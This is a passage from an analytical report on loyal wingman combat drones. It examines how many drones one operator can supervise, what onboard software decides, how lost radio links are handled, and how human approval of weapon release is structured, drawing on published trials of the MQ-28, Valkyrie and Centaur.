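The same formula gives the neglect time needed to control a given number of drones. For one person to control five, the neglect time must be four times the interaction time, or 160 seconds if each interaction still takes 40. Three drones would require only 80 seconds. Australia's defence industry minister said at the Australian Department of Defence's *Press conference, Sydney* (2025) that he wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft. That ratio is for the whole fleet, however, and the crew of an E-7A could control some of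 the drones instead of the fighter pilots.

Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes that the drones ask for attention in a neat sequence. In combat they are likely to ask together. An enemy missile launch, for instance, may force all four drones to change course, and the fourth then waits two minutes while the controller deals with the others. The controller may also fail to notice that a drone needs help, or may take time to remember what it was doing. If such delays average 20 seconds for each interaction, adding them to the interaction time gives:

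120/(40 + 20) + 1 = 3

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell studied these delays in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). In their simulation, including waiting times reduced the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%. The largest cause was loss of situation awareness, meaning that the operator did not realise a drone needed attention. The prediction still fell by 36% when the system acted on its own unless the operator objected.

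Neglect time also changes during a flight. A drone crossing friendly airspace may need no instructions for ten minutes, but near enemy fighters it might need new ones within seconds. A pilot who can direct five drones on the way to a battle may therefore manage only one or two once it starts. The pilot also has to fly, and if flying takes half of the pilot's attention, a 40-second interaction takes 80 seconds and the fan-out in the original example falls from 4 to 2.5.

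A high fan-out can also reflect poor oversight. Cutting each interaction from 40 seconds to 10 would raise the fan-out from 4 drones to 13, but if the interaction is a decision about a target, the controller may have saved the time by hardly looking.

### What happens in simulators

Johann Uhrmann and Axel Schulte of the Bundeswehr University Munich have tested a way to shorten crews' interactions with drones. In experiments described in *Concept, Design and Evaluation of Cognitive Task-based UAV Guidance* (2012), German army helicopter pilots flew transport missions in a cockpit simulator. One crew member flew the helicopter and the other, the commander, directed three reconnaissance drones. The commander gave each drone tasks, such as scouting a route or watching a landing site, and software on the drone worked out how to do them. If the commander left out a necessary step, the software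 could add it.

The crews could manage three drones this way, which supports giving orders as tasks. But the commander had a colleague to fly the helicopter, so the result is stronger evidence for two-seat fighters than for single-seat ones. The drones were also scouting rather than choosing targets for weapons.

Munich researchers Gangl, Lettl and Schulte (2013) later put German air force pilots in a single-seat fighter simulator with several combat drones, using software that divided the work among the drones. The pilot could give the team one order instead of ordering each drone separately. This saves time, though the pilot may know less about which drone will do what.

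Dixon, Wickens and Chang tested two aids for drone pilots in *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2005). Thirty-six licensed pilots controlled one and then two simulated drones, keeping them on course, searching for targets and monitoring their systems. Some had no automation, some had sound alerts for system faults, and some had an autopilot. Both aids improved performance overall, but only the autopilot also helped pilots find targets. Relieving controllers of the flying seems to free their attention for more important decisions, at least when the automation is reliable and there are only two drones.

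The largest numbers of vehicles per operator come from research on missiles. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight to urgent targets. Performance and situation awareness fell significantly with 16 missiles. Twelve per operator is far above any ratio that Australia or Britain has proposed, but these missiles mostly flew themselves, and the operators sat at a desk and were not under fire.

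Research has also found that performance tended to drop once people were busy more than about 70% of the time. In the fan-out example, each drone needs 40 seconds of attention in every 160, so four drones keep the controller busy all the time, three for 75% of it and two for 50%. If the 70% threshold carries over to air combat, which nobody has established, the controller in that example could comfortably handle two drones.

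## What the drone decides for itself in flight

The more a loyal wingman's software can do, the longer a controller can leave it alone. If a pilot orders it to scan a sector, the drone works out its own path and manages its own sensors, within the level of autonomy its operators have granted it, according to Airbus' *Everything you need to know about uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft* (2026). Carrying out that order involves dozens of smaller decisions, and although none of them is a decision to fire a weapon, several affect which targets a person will later be able to fire at.

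### From an order to a flight path

The table lists the main functions below weapon release, with a typical limit for each. Manufacturers seldom publish their own.

| Function | What goes in | What the software returns | A typical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off and landing | Position, airspeed, height, wind, runway data | Throttle, steering and brake commands | Abandon the landing if too far off the approach path |
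| Route and collision avoidance | Destination, fuel, map, known threats, nearby traffic | Waypoints, heights and speeds | Stay inside a boundary and a set distance from other aircraft |
| Formation | Position and speed of the lead aircraft | Small changes of speed and heading | Never come closer than a set distance |
| Sensor pointing | Search area, existing tracks, the drone's position | Camera angles and radar beam directions | Keep the radar silent in certain areas |
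| Sharing work among drones | Tasks, and each drone's position, fuel and equipment | A task for each drone | Give jamming tasks only to drones with permission to jam |
| Manoeuvre against a threat | Missile and radar warnings, speed, height | A turn, climb or dive, with flares or jamming | Stay above a minimum height and within the airframe's strength |
| Target recognition and ranking | Images, radar returns, a library of known types | A label with a confidence score, and a ranked list | Show nothing below a set score |

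A geographic boundary is stored as a list of coordinates. A route planner can either reject every route that crosses the boundary or add a penalty to such routes. With a penalty, the planner may still choose a route that crosses the boundary if it saves enough fuel, so only rejection makes the boundary a strict limit.

The drone also has to turn in time. The radius of a level turn depends on speed (v), gravity (g) and the angle of bank (φ):

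r = v² / (g × tan φ)

D'Urso reported that the Valkyrie reached Mach 0.8 on its European flight, which is about 240 metres per second at high altitude. At that speed and 45 degrees of bank, its turning radius is 240² / (9.81 × 1), or about 5.9 kilometres, so a drone flying straight at the boundary must start turning at least that far away. If the software and the roll into the turn together take three seconds, it must start another 720 metres away.

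This only works if the drone knows where it is. Airbus promises that its wingmen can carry on when jamming blocks satellite navigation. They would then need other methods, such as inertial sensors, whose error typically grows by about a mile every hour. After an hour of jamming, a drone could be outside the boundary while its software calculates that it is inside, unless the planners left a margin for this error.

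Designers can add a separate, simpler program that checks each command before it reaches the controls and overrides a dangerous one. The American F-16 has had a similar safeguard since 2014. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system predicts the flight path, compares it with a terrain map and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot has not done so in time. The same kind of check could keep a drone from crossing a boundary, whatever software chose the route.

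Software can calculate how to divide tasks among drones, but a person has to choose what it should minimise. Suppose drone A is four minutes from one radar site and five from another, while drone B is five minutes from the first and ten from the second. If A goes to the first site because it is nearest, it arrives in four minutes, but B takes ten to reach the second. If they swap, both sites are covered in five. But if the first site is about to fire, the extra minute there may matter more than the total flight time, and the software will account for that only if someone has set it to do so.

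Limits can also conflict. The CA-1 will carry CAIRAS, a missile warning system from the German sensor company Hensoldt (*Helsing und Hensoldt machen Fortschritte bei CA-1* (2026)). When such a system detects a missile, the best escape may be a hard turn across a national border. Designers or commanders must decide before take-off whether the drone should cross the border or stay on its side at greater risk of being hit, because there will be no time to consult a human in flight.

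### Written rules and trained networks

Programmers can write these functions as rules. A collision avoidance rule might make the drone climb if another aircraft will pass within 500 metres in the next 30 seconds. Engineers can read the rule, test it on both sides of the 500-metre threshold and trace a failure to the line of code that caused it. Software of this kind can fly a whole mission. Boeing's *How MQ-25A flies safely with no onboard pilot* (2026) says that the US Navy's MQ-25A tanker drone "autonomously" executed a predetermined plan on its first operational-model flight in April 2026, though that description leaves open how much the aircraft chose for itself.

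A neural network contains a large set of numbers that training adjusts until its outputs are good enough. Developers train it to recognise targets with labelled pictures, and can teach it to fight using reinforcement learning, in which the software plays through simulated engagements and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. Networks can handle tasks that are hard to put into rules, such as recognising a half-hidden missile launcher in poor light.

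Neural networks are harder to test than written rules because nobody can read a network's numerical weights as a list of conditions. A rule with ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 combinations, and a computer can try them all. A black-and-white picture only 100 pixels square has 2 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, so testers can try only a tiny sample. The network may behave differently on the pictures they didn't try, since small changes to an image can produce a different label. Retraining a network to fix one mistake can also change its behaviour elsewhere, which makes earlier tests less useful.

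Flight hours alone can't make up for this. If a system runs for n hours without a failure, and conditions stay the same, statisticians can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3/n times an hour. By 2025 the MQ-28 had 150 hours of flight testing and more than 20,000 hours of virtual testing (EX2's *Boeing, RAAF prove Ghost Bat operational effectiveness*). Suppose none of those hours had produced a serious software fault:

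3/150 = 0.02, or one failure in 50 hours

3/20,000 = 0.00015, or one failure in about 6,700 hours

The virtual figure is far better, but it applies to the real aircraft only as far as the simulator reproduces the weather, sensors and enemies that matter. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever the software changes. American engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights of the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI agents flew with pilots aboard.

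The same statistics apply to written rules, but engineers can supplement the flight hours by inspecting the code. Rules also fail in situations their engineers did not foresee. A sensible design might therefore use a trained network to recognise objects or suggest a manoeuvre, and written rules to enforce height, distance and boundary limits. This design protects the aircraft reasonably well but helps much less when the network mislabels an object, because no simple rule can distinguish a launcher from a lorry.

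### The Ghost Bat

Boeing's 2025 demonstrations of the MQ-28 covered autonomous behaviours, several drones working together, and data fusion, in which software merges the drones' sensor data and sends the result to a crewed aircraft (Janes). Boeing described these capabilities as validated, but it has said less about how often the software failed or needed help.

In the December 2025 missile firing, the crewed F/A-18F identified and tracked the target. The F/A-18F, MQ-28 and E-7A shared the data, and the MQ-28 adjusted its own position before receiving authorisation from the E-7A (Boeing). The drone's own system then worked out the firing solution, meaning when and from where the missile could hit (AIN's *Full Speed Ahead for Boeing MQ-28 Collaborative Combat Ghost Bat* (2026)). The trial is good evidence of autonomous positioning but weak evidence of autonomous target recognition, because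 the crewed fighter supplied the target.

In the bomb test that Boeing announced in December 2026, the drone chose a path to the release point that reduced its exposure to simulated threats, and afterwards landed itself (Newdick and Rogoway). This takes more autonomy than following waypoints, although avoiding threats is much easier if their positions are loaded before take-off than if they appear during the flight.

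It is hard to tell which of these functions use trained networks. Boeing's *Advancing into the future* (2025) mentions artificial intelligence and machine learning only in general terms, across the company's defence aircraft. The answer may also vary between customers. *Boeing Unveils New Capabilities for MQ-28 Ghost Bat* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the upgraded design will let each customer tailor the mission autonomy, so an Australian MQ-28 could behave differently from an exported one with the same airframe.

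### MARS and MindShare

Airbus uses two names for the software that will fly the Valkyrie. *The brain behind the mission* (Airbus, 2026) compares MARS, the onboard computing system, to a body, and MindShare, which plans missions and coordinates aircraft, to its brain. In a March press release, Airbus (2026) said MindShare replaces the missing pilot and can spread across many crewed and uncrewed aircraft. By July the company was calling a suite with similar functions "MARS Autonomy", and it is unclear how much of that is MindShare renamed.

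The software has flown, but on much smaller aircraft. In October 2024, MindShare and an application from Helsing coordinated two Czech Primoco surveillance drones on a joint mission over a European test range, with people only supervising. At the Berlin air show in June 2026, two Primocos publicly flew two surveillance missions, one designed to cover the ground faster by dividing the work between them (Airbus (2026)).

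Thomas Schmitt, who manages the programme, gave the example of an order to find all the surface-to-air missile systems in an area and send back their coordinates and a video. The software divides the search among the drones, plans their routes, keeps them apart and recognises the targets. Schmitt said that the drones share "one single brain". Each drone immediately receives what the others detect, which helps them coordinate, but if one drone misidentifies an object, the error can spread to the whole group.

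The Berlin flights show that Airbus can get two slow drones to divide a search. Autonomy is much harder for a Valkyrie flying near Mach 0.8, under fire and with its radio jammed, and the Valkyrie's first European flight did not test MARS.

### Centaur on the Gripen

Helsing's Centaur, an AI agent trained for air combat, has flown a Gripen E fighter. Saab and Helsing conducted three flights over the Baltic on 28 May and 3 June 2025 under a contract from the Swedish procurement agency (Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*). With a pilot aboard throughout, Centaur took control and manoeuvred for combat beyond visual range, where missiles and radar matter more than tight turns. On the third flight, it used live sensor data to track its opponent, a real Gripen D with a pilot aboard (Breaking Defense).

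Accounts differ on what Centaur did about weapons. Defence Industry Europe wrote that Centaur "issued fire commands", which might suggest that it could shoot. Felstead (2025), in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur AI*, wrote that it cued the pilot to fire. Saab also described a cue, which is the safer reading. Centaur chose the manoeuvre and the moment to fire, but the pilot kept control of firing. No real missile would have been launched in any case, because there was a person in the other aircraft.

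Helsing trained Centaur with reinforcement learning (Helsing's *CA-1 Europa Autonomous Uncrewed Combat Aerial Vehicle*). Antoine Bordes, Helsing's head of AI, said it reached human-level performance within 24 hours of training, and Saab integrated it into the Gripen in six months (The Aviationist's *Helsing Unveils CA-1 Europa Autonomous UCAV* (2025)). That speed is attractive to an air force facing new enemy tactics, but testers would have to keep up.

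In September 2026 two former military pilots, one German and one Mexican, fought Centaur in a simulator in Munich and lost several times (*KI-Pilot schlägt menschliche Piloten* (2026)). There is no public score for the whole contest. Helsing's technology chief, Robert Fink, said at the event that the company no longer depends on real recordings of terrain, weather and enemy aircraft. Its engineers enter the conditions they want, and another AI system generates the training environment. This makes rare situations easy to practise. But if the generated world contains an error, such as an enemy radar that is slightly too weak, Centaur may learn a tactic that fails in the real world, and a test in the same simulator would not reveal it.

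Helsing plans to put Centaur, Europe's most advanced combat agent, in the CA-1, along with Cirra for electronic warfare and Symphony for coordinating several aircraft. The CA-1 unveiled in 2025 was a "full-size design study" (Breaking Defense's *Germany’s Helsing unveils AI enabled CA-1 Europa UCAV* (2025)), so the drone has not yet flown, although Centaur has flown in a crewed fighter.

### Chinese research and Russian claims

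China has published more about AI pilots than about the software in its wingman drones. In June 2021 the state newspaper *Global Times* reported that Fang Guoyu, an experienced fighter pilot, had lost a simulated dogfight to an AI opponent that his unit used for training. Fang had beaten it easily at first, but it improved with data from each fight.

Huang Juntao and colleagues at a Chinese aerodynamics research centre described a later dogfight between two real aircraft, both small and uncrewed, one flown by AI and the other by a person on the ground. The AI won in about 90 seconds, the *South China Morning Post* reported in March 2023. The human pilot had no cockpit view or sense of acceleration, which probably helped the AI. Even so, the test shows that Chinese researchers had flown a combat agent outside the simulator two years before the Gripen flights, though on a much smaller aircraft.

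No public evidence connects this research to the FH-97A. When a model of the drone appeared at the Zhuhai air show in November 2022, its designers called the drone an "intelligent assistant" for the pilot. That could mean that its software ranks targets or only that it forwards its radar picture, and it is impossible to tell which from a model.

Russian claims for the S-70 are vaguer still. On its first flight, on 3 August 2019, it circled an airfield for just over 20 minutes at about 600 metres. Its "automated" flight with the Su-57 a month later may have involved no more choice than that, as NATO defines "automated". The state news agency RIA Novosti reported in December 2020 that the S-70 had flown with simulated air-to-air missiles. Such a test checks whether the drone's electronics can work with a missile's seeker, and doesn't require the drone to recognise or choose a target.

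### How the options narrow

When Airbus and Helsing agreed to work together in 2024, Airbus's defence chief, Michael Schoellhorn, said that fighter pilots would "always have the decision-making authority" (Airbus (2024)). He also assigned target reconnaissance to the drone. Pilots can keep that authority, but a drone that finds the targets still has a large influence on their decisions.

Suppose a drone is ordered to find every missile launcher in an area with 5 launchers and 100 other vehicles. Its recognition software detects 80% of the launchers and mistakes 10% of the other vehicles for launchers, so the controller sees 14 boxes on the screen, 4 right and 10 wrong. Checking them is slow, so an engineer raises the confidence score needed for display. The software then detects 60% of the launchers and mislabels 1% of the other vehicles, so the controller sees 3 real launchers and 1 false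 one.

The second screen looks much better and is safer for the people in the other vehicles, but it leaves out two launchers instead of one. The controller can reject a false box after looking at the video, but cannot approve or ask about a launcher that never appears. An engineer chose the number that sets this trade-off, perhaps months earlier.

The drone's flight path can also limit which targets the pilot can choose. A drone might detect a fighter 60 kilometres to the north and a bomber 60 kilometres to the south. Its software ranks the fighter first, as the more immediate danger, and flies north at 240 metres per second, covering 43 kilometres in the three minutes it takes to confirm what both aircraft are. If they have stayed roughly where they were, the fighter is now 17 kilometres away and the bomber 103. With a missile that is effective to 80 kilometres, the pilot can approve or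 refuse an attack on the fighter, but the bomber, which might have been the better target, is now out of range.

Some narrowing is unavoidable because no pilot can examine 105 vehicles while flying, and radar operators and intelligence officers filtered information for pilots long before AI. But a pilot can ask an intelligence officer what else was on the list, and designers could build something similar into drones. The screen could show rejected contacts faintly. The controller could choose the ranking rule before take-off, or the drone could prompt the controller before a turn that would put another target out of reach. All of these would take up some of the attention that the automation was supposed to save.

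Airbus says its operators authorise all "critical decisions", while the software handles non-critical operations under their supervision. In its list of MARS Autonomy's functions, Airbus puts automatic target recognition under "data distribution", next to live video streaming. That is a strange place for it, because target recognition goes beyond showing the controller a vehicle and identifies it, for example as a missile launcher.

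## What happens when the link is lost

A controller needs a radio link to the drone to approve an attack, refuse it or ask what else the drone has found. When the link fails, the drone switches to its lost-link behaviour. People have to choose that behaviour in advance, without knowing what the drone will be doing when it loses contact.

### How a link fails

The uplink carries orders to the drone, and the downlink carries its position, pictures and replies back. If only the uplink fails, a controller may see the drone make a mistake and be unable to stop it. Orders may still arrive if only the downlink fails, but the controller cannot see their effect. According to the US Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009), an MQ-1 Predator lost its downlink in May 2009 and did not return to base. Investigators had found no crash site when they reported in September.

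Obstacles and distance weaken a signal. *Requirements and Technologies Towards UAM* (2020), a study of communications for urban air transport, estimates that obstacles can weaken a signal by several tens of decibels, which may be enough to cut the link. A loss of 30 decibels leaves a thousandth of the power. Hills can weaken a low-flying drone's signal in the same way.

A jammer transmits on the frequencies the link uses and drowns out its signal. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so the nearer transmitter has a large advantage. Suppose a drone is 500 miles from its pilot, as in the British plan, and 50 miles from an enemy jammer. With equal power and similar antennas, the jammer's signal at the drone is 100 times as strong as the pilot's, since (500/50)² = 100. Narrow beams and radios that hop between frequencies can offset much of this advantage. An enemy can also flood the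 channels aircraft use to request a connection.

If an enemy destroys the control aircraft, the drone loses its link even though its own radio still works. Sometimes investigators never find out why a link failed. Aviation Today's *Lost satellite link caused 2017 MQ-1B mishap, Air Force accident report finds* (2019) describes a Predator that disappeared after its crew lost the satellite link 16 hours into a mission, for what investigators called "unknown reasons".

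Different causes of a lost link can look the same to the drone, because in each case it stops receiving messages. But the best response depends on the cause. A drone behind a hill should wait a few seconds, a jammed one should probably move, and one that has lost its control aircraft needs a new controller.

### How the drone detects a failure

Many drones and ground stations exchange a heartbeat, a short message sent at regular intervals to confirm that the link works. *DesCert* (2022), a paper on certifying software, gives an example in which a small drone treats three seconds without a heartbeat as a lost link. The drone then flies to a preset rally point, circles and tries to hold a connection for five seconds. If it succeeds, it finishes the mission, and if not, it returns to its launch point. It also returns after three interruptions, because the link is then considered unreliable.

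A short time limit makes a drone abandon useful missions whenever a wing briefly blocks its antenna, while a long one lets it carry on under old orders. A strict count can also be exploited, since an enemy who knew the rule in the *DesCert* example could send the drone home with three short bursts of jamming.

Regular transmissions can reveal a stealthy drone's position. Designers could schedule contact only every two minutes, but a drone that lost its link just after one contact would then fly for almost two minutes before detecting the failure.

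### What the drone can do next

Designers can choose from several behaviours, and each requires decisions from people beforehand.

| Behaviour | What people must decide beforehand | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | A safe route, a usable runway and a fuel reserve | Friendly air defences mistake it for an enemy, or an attack has closed the runway |
| Hold | Where to circle, at what height and for how long | It runs short of fuel or becomes an easy target |
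| Fly to a recovery point | A place where contact is likely to return | The jamming reaches that place too |
| Continue without weapons | Which tasks it may finish, and a lock on its weapons | It cannot report what it finds, and its jamming may disrupt friendly forces |
| Pass to another controller | Who takes over, in what order and with what permissions | Nobody takes over, or two people give conflicting orders |
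| Continue against approved targets | Which targets, in what area and until when | The target has moved, or civilians have arrived |
| Destroy itself | What triggers destruction, and where wreckage may fall | A false alarm wastes the aircraft, or debris hits people |

A drone can combine these behaviours. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) proposes that a small drone hover during a temporary outage, return to base if communications fail permanently, and make an emergency landing if navigation also fails. If it cannot land safely, it stops its engines and opens a parachute. A jet such as the MQ-28 cannot hover and needs a runway, so it has fewer options.

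Returning to base sometimes works well in peacetime. ItaMilRadar's *Technical problem for a USAF Global Hawk* (2022) describes an American surveillance drone that signalled over Greece that it had lost communications. It flew on for about 40 minutes, turned back towards Sicily, regained contact over the Ionian Sea and resumed its mission. But a wingman that flew on for that long at 240 metres per second would cover 576 kilometres, which could take it far into enemy territory.

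To return home, the drone also needs its current position and its home position, and jamming can disrupt satellite navigation along with the link. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) searched online forums and concluded that the return-home setting was the most common cause of small drones flying away. Hobbyists' accounts are weak evidence about military aircraft, but any drone with the wrong home position stored will return to the wrong place.

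If someone else can take control, the drone need not return home, but this requires another link. Military Aerospace's *GA-ASI, US Air Force demonstrate advanced crewed-uncrewed teaming* reports that a trial pairing an MQ-20 with an F-35 used low-orbit satellites, which made it less dependent on a direct radio path. Defense Daily's *Boeing Demos MQ-25 MUM-T Capabilities Without Ground Control Comms* describes a simulation in which the MQ-25 tanker drone communicated with an E-2D and an F/A-18 without a ground operator. These trials show that designers can provide alternative routes for orders, but they are weaker evidence that a crew could take over suddenly in combat.

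A new controller may also arrive late in the mission. In an experiment in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), researchers shut down the program commanding a drone survey. The mission software carried on for 243 seconds with no controller and reached four more points on its list. When a replacement joined, the mission was 96% complete. Joining that late does no harm in a survey, but in a strike the attack might come in the remaining 4%.

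### When the link comes back

Contact can return at a dangerous moment. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes an MQ-9 Reaper's landing at Kanoya, Japan, in August 2023. The pilot moved the throttle to idle, and three seconds after touchdown the uplink failed. The lost-link software applied full power and the aircraft took off again, as the software's designers intended. Six seconds after lift-off the uplink returned, which gave control back to the pilot, whose throttle was still at idle. The engine dropped to idle, and the Reaper stalled and crashed, a loss of $21.5 million.

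The investigators blamed the lost uplink and the crew, who should have matched the throttle to the aircraft's new setting or switched off the ground transmitter. The crew could see that the Reaper was going around but did not realise that the lost-link software was flying it.

A wingman could make a similar mistake with a weapon. If a controller approves a shot just before an outage and the message arrives after the link returns, the drone may fire when the controller would no longer approve it. It would be safer for the drone to discard old messages and request approval again.

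### A drone that no longer obeys

On 5 October 2024 a Russian fighter apparently shot down the S-70 Okhotnik it was accompanying near Kostyantynivka, in eastern Ukraine. The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024) describes footage of two condensation trails and a streak of smoke from the rear aircraft to the one in front. The fighter was probably a Su-57, but Jennings wrote in *Ukraine conflict* that the video was not clear enough to confirm this.

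The cause is inferred, because neither government had commented officially when journalists reported the loss. Analysts cited in the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* thought Russia had lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. Jennings noted that unnamed Russian officials instead described a malfunction during a test flight and said the fighter had destroyed the drone for safety. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims* relayed reports that a malfunction had cut the drone's contact with a ground operator. These explanations are compatible, because a technical fault can break a link just as jamming can.

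Whatever the cause, nobody managed to bring the drone home. The BBC suggested that the fighter may have been trying to restore contact before its pilot or commanders decided to destroy the drone to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. The wreckage still fell on Ukrainian-held ground, along with the remains of a glide bomb. Shooting down a drone removes the immediate danger but may still give the enemy its electronics. It also requires an armed aircraft nearby, which a pilot directing drones 500 miles ahead would not have.

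The United States also shot down one of its own drones, over Afghanistan in September 2009, and acknowledged it. The US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* says that the crew had lost control of a Reaper on a course that would take it out of the country. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that the drone was armed and heading for Tajikistan, and that an F-15E shot it down after repeated attempts to regain control. It hit a remote mountainside, with no reports of civilian casualties. The Americans had time, a fighter within reach and empty land below, whereas the S-70 was about 20 kilometres from the front line.

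### Three minutes without contact

Suppose a pilot approves an attack on an enemy jet 100 kilometres from the drone, and the link then fails for 180 seconds. With assumed speeds of 240 metres per second for the drone and 250 for the jet, they cover:

240 × 180 = 43,200 metres, or about 43 kilometres

250 × 180 = 45,000 metres, or 45 kilometres

The gap shrinks from 100 kilometres to 12 if they fly straight towards each other, and grows to 188 if they fly directly apart. The jet could have reached any point within 45 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 6,400 square kilometres that may contain other aircraft.

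The drone's own sensors can remove much of this uncertainty if they track the jet throughout. If they lose it and then detect a jet nearby, the software has to establish that it is the same one, because the pilot approved an attack on a particular aircraft and a similar radar return 30 kilometres away may come from a different one.

### When an approval expires

No single time limit on an approval to attack suits every target, because targets move at different speeds. If commanders decided that an approval should lapse once the target could have moved five kilometres, it would last 20 seconds for a target moving at 250 metres per second and about five and a half minutes for a missile launcher driving at 15 metres per second. An approval to attack a bridge would never lapse under this rule, because a bridge doesn't move.

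An approval to bomb a bridge can go out of date. A bus may drive onto it, friendly troops may capture it, or the two sides may agree to a ceasefire. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. A controller who learns this during an outage cannot order the drone to stop.

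Programmers can attach conditions to an approval. It might hold for 20 seconds, inside a set area, and only while the drone's sensors keep an unbroken track of the target. The strictest condition requires a working link at the moment of firing, so a lost link cancels every approval. This prevents a drone from launching a missile on an approval given half an hour earlier, though it may still be impossible to recall the missile after launch.

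The effect of losing the link can depend on when it fails, as Helsing's HX-2 shows. The HX-2 is a small drone that destroys itself on its target, so it is closer to a missile than to a wingman. According to UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*, the drone flies to the area and finds the reported target, an operator confirms it, and the drone then attacks by itself. Helsing describes the operator as "on the loop", but a weapon that needs confirmation before it attacks has a human in the loop. Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK* reports that the HX-2 can still hit its target if the link fails during the final approach.

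If the link fails before the operator confirms the target, any attack would lack human approval. Janes took Helsing's claim that the HX-2 is immune to electronic warfare to mean that it could still search for, identify and engage targets without its operator. Calibre Defence says that letting the software decide would be technically feasible but that Helsing leaves the decision to people for ethical reasons. Both can be true if the drone is able to attack without its operator but its settings forbid it. A customer or a later software update could then change the setting that keeps a human involved.

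### What the programmes have said

Neither Boeing nor the Australian air force appears to have published what an MQ-28 does when its link fails. In its account of the bomb test it announced in December 2026, Boeing does not say what would have happened if the link had failed after the operator gave approval. In an article on the MQ-28's missile firing, Army Recognition describes the drone as designed for places where human control may be "limited or intermittent". The article is not fully reliable, because it also credits the F/A-18F with the engagement in which the MQ-28 fired the missile. The Royal Australian Air Force's *Loyal Wingman* presents the MQ-28 as a way to investigate how much autonomy is compatible with Australia's legal and ethical obligations, so the lost-link rules may not be final.

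Airbus (2026) says that operators authorise critical decisions, but does not explain what happens if the operator is out of reach. A drone that held fire during an outage would comply with this rule, but on a literal reading, a drone that fired ten minutes into the outage on an approval it already had would comply too. Airbus' *Autonomy meets intelligent teamwork* adds that a pilot or ground operator supervises the drone during operations, which is impossible when the link is down. Airbus has also worked with Shield AI (2025), an American company that sells autonomy software for missions without communications.

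Helsing's *Fact sheet* (2025) advertises "fully autonomous operations in contested and denied environments" for the CA-1 Europa. "Denied" normally means that jamming has blocked communications or satellite navigation. Helsing does not define "fully autonomous" there or say whether it includes firing, so the phrase could mean only that the drone flies and navigates by itself.

Britain has not chosen a design for StormFighter, so it has no lost-link behaviour to disclose yet. The Royal Air Force says in its strategy that it wants such aircraft for the "most contested or degraded" battlespaces, where outages are likely to be common. StormShroud carries jammers rather than missiles, so the question is narrower: whether it should keep jamming after losing its link. Doing so might protect a crewed jet, or interfere with friendly forces who could not tell it to stop. The Royal Air Force says work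 on StormShroud's advanced autonomy has begun.

The film of China's GJ-11 shows the drone flying in formation with an apparently working link, so it does not show what the drone does when the link is lost. For Russia, the loss of the S-70 reveals more about this than any of the 2019 test flights. If a lost link caused it, the programmed response either failed or did not include returning to base.

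### The argument from jamming

Supporters of autonomous attack argue that it is necessary because a serious enemy will jam communications, and a drone that needs human approval cannot fire while it is jammed. A fairly cheap transmitter could therefore disarm an expensive aircraft just when a pilot depends on it. An opponent whose drones need no approval would keep shooting. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* argues more generally that autonomy lets drones carry out missions without satellite or communication links.

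Supporters of human approval can reply that flying without a link and firing without one are separate abilities. A jammed wingman can still navigate, jam radars, act as a decoy, draw missiles away from a crewed aircraft and bring its weapons home. The United States, which expects to face heavy jamming, makes this distinction for its own wingmen. The US Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says they "will not autonomously employ weapons". This statement, too, leaves open how long a human's approval lasts.

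If drones can't fire without human approval, jamming can reduce the number of shots a force gets. If ten drones each get one chance to shoot and jamming blocks approval for four of them, the force gets six shots instead of ten. To get ten at the same rate of jamming, it would need 10/0.6, or about 17 drones. At the reported cost of a Valkyrie, around 20 million euros, the extra seven would cost about 140 million euros. Air forces want these drones partly because they can afford many of them, so they may be able to make up for some of the lost shots by buying more.

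More drones will not help if jamming cuts every link at once. Drones that need human approval in flight then cannot fire, and a crewed aircraft and its crew may be lost. This is the strongest argument for autonomous attack, especially in air combat, where targets move too fast for early approval to be much use. A commander can approve an attack on a bridge or a fixed radar before take-off, as with a cruise missile, so jamming is less of a reason to let software choose those targets.

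However, a jammed drone also has less information. In the Ghost Bat's missile test, the crewed F/A-18F supplied the targeting data, and without a link, the MQ-28 would have had only its own sensors. Software would take over the decision to fire when it had the least evidence about the target.

A rule that allowed autonomous fire only during an outage would also give commanders an incentive to turn off the radio when they found approvals too slow. The enemy could switch the drone into the same autonomous mode by jamming it.

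## How a weapon release is authorised

The MQ-28 has released a weapon in two publicised trials, first a missile and then a bomb. Both times, the radio link worked and a person gave permission before the drone released the weapon. It is much less clear what the permission covered and how much the person knew.

### The missile shot at Woomera

The Australian air force held the first trial, Kareela 25-4, on 8 December 2025. The target was a Phoenix, a jet-powered drone that staff of the company QinetiQ launched from the ground, as shown in video that accompanied The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025). The engagement went roughly as follows:

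1. The MQ-28, an E-7A radar aircraft and an F/A-18F fighter took off separately.
2. An operator aboard the E-7A took custody of the drone.
3. The F/A-18F, flying in formation with the drone, identified and tracked the target.
4. All three aircraft received the targeting data.
5. The drone moved into position to fire.
6. The E-7A authorised the attack.
7. The drone dropped an AIM-120 missile, whose motor lit once it had fallen clear.
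8. The missile destroyed the target.

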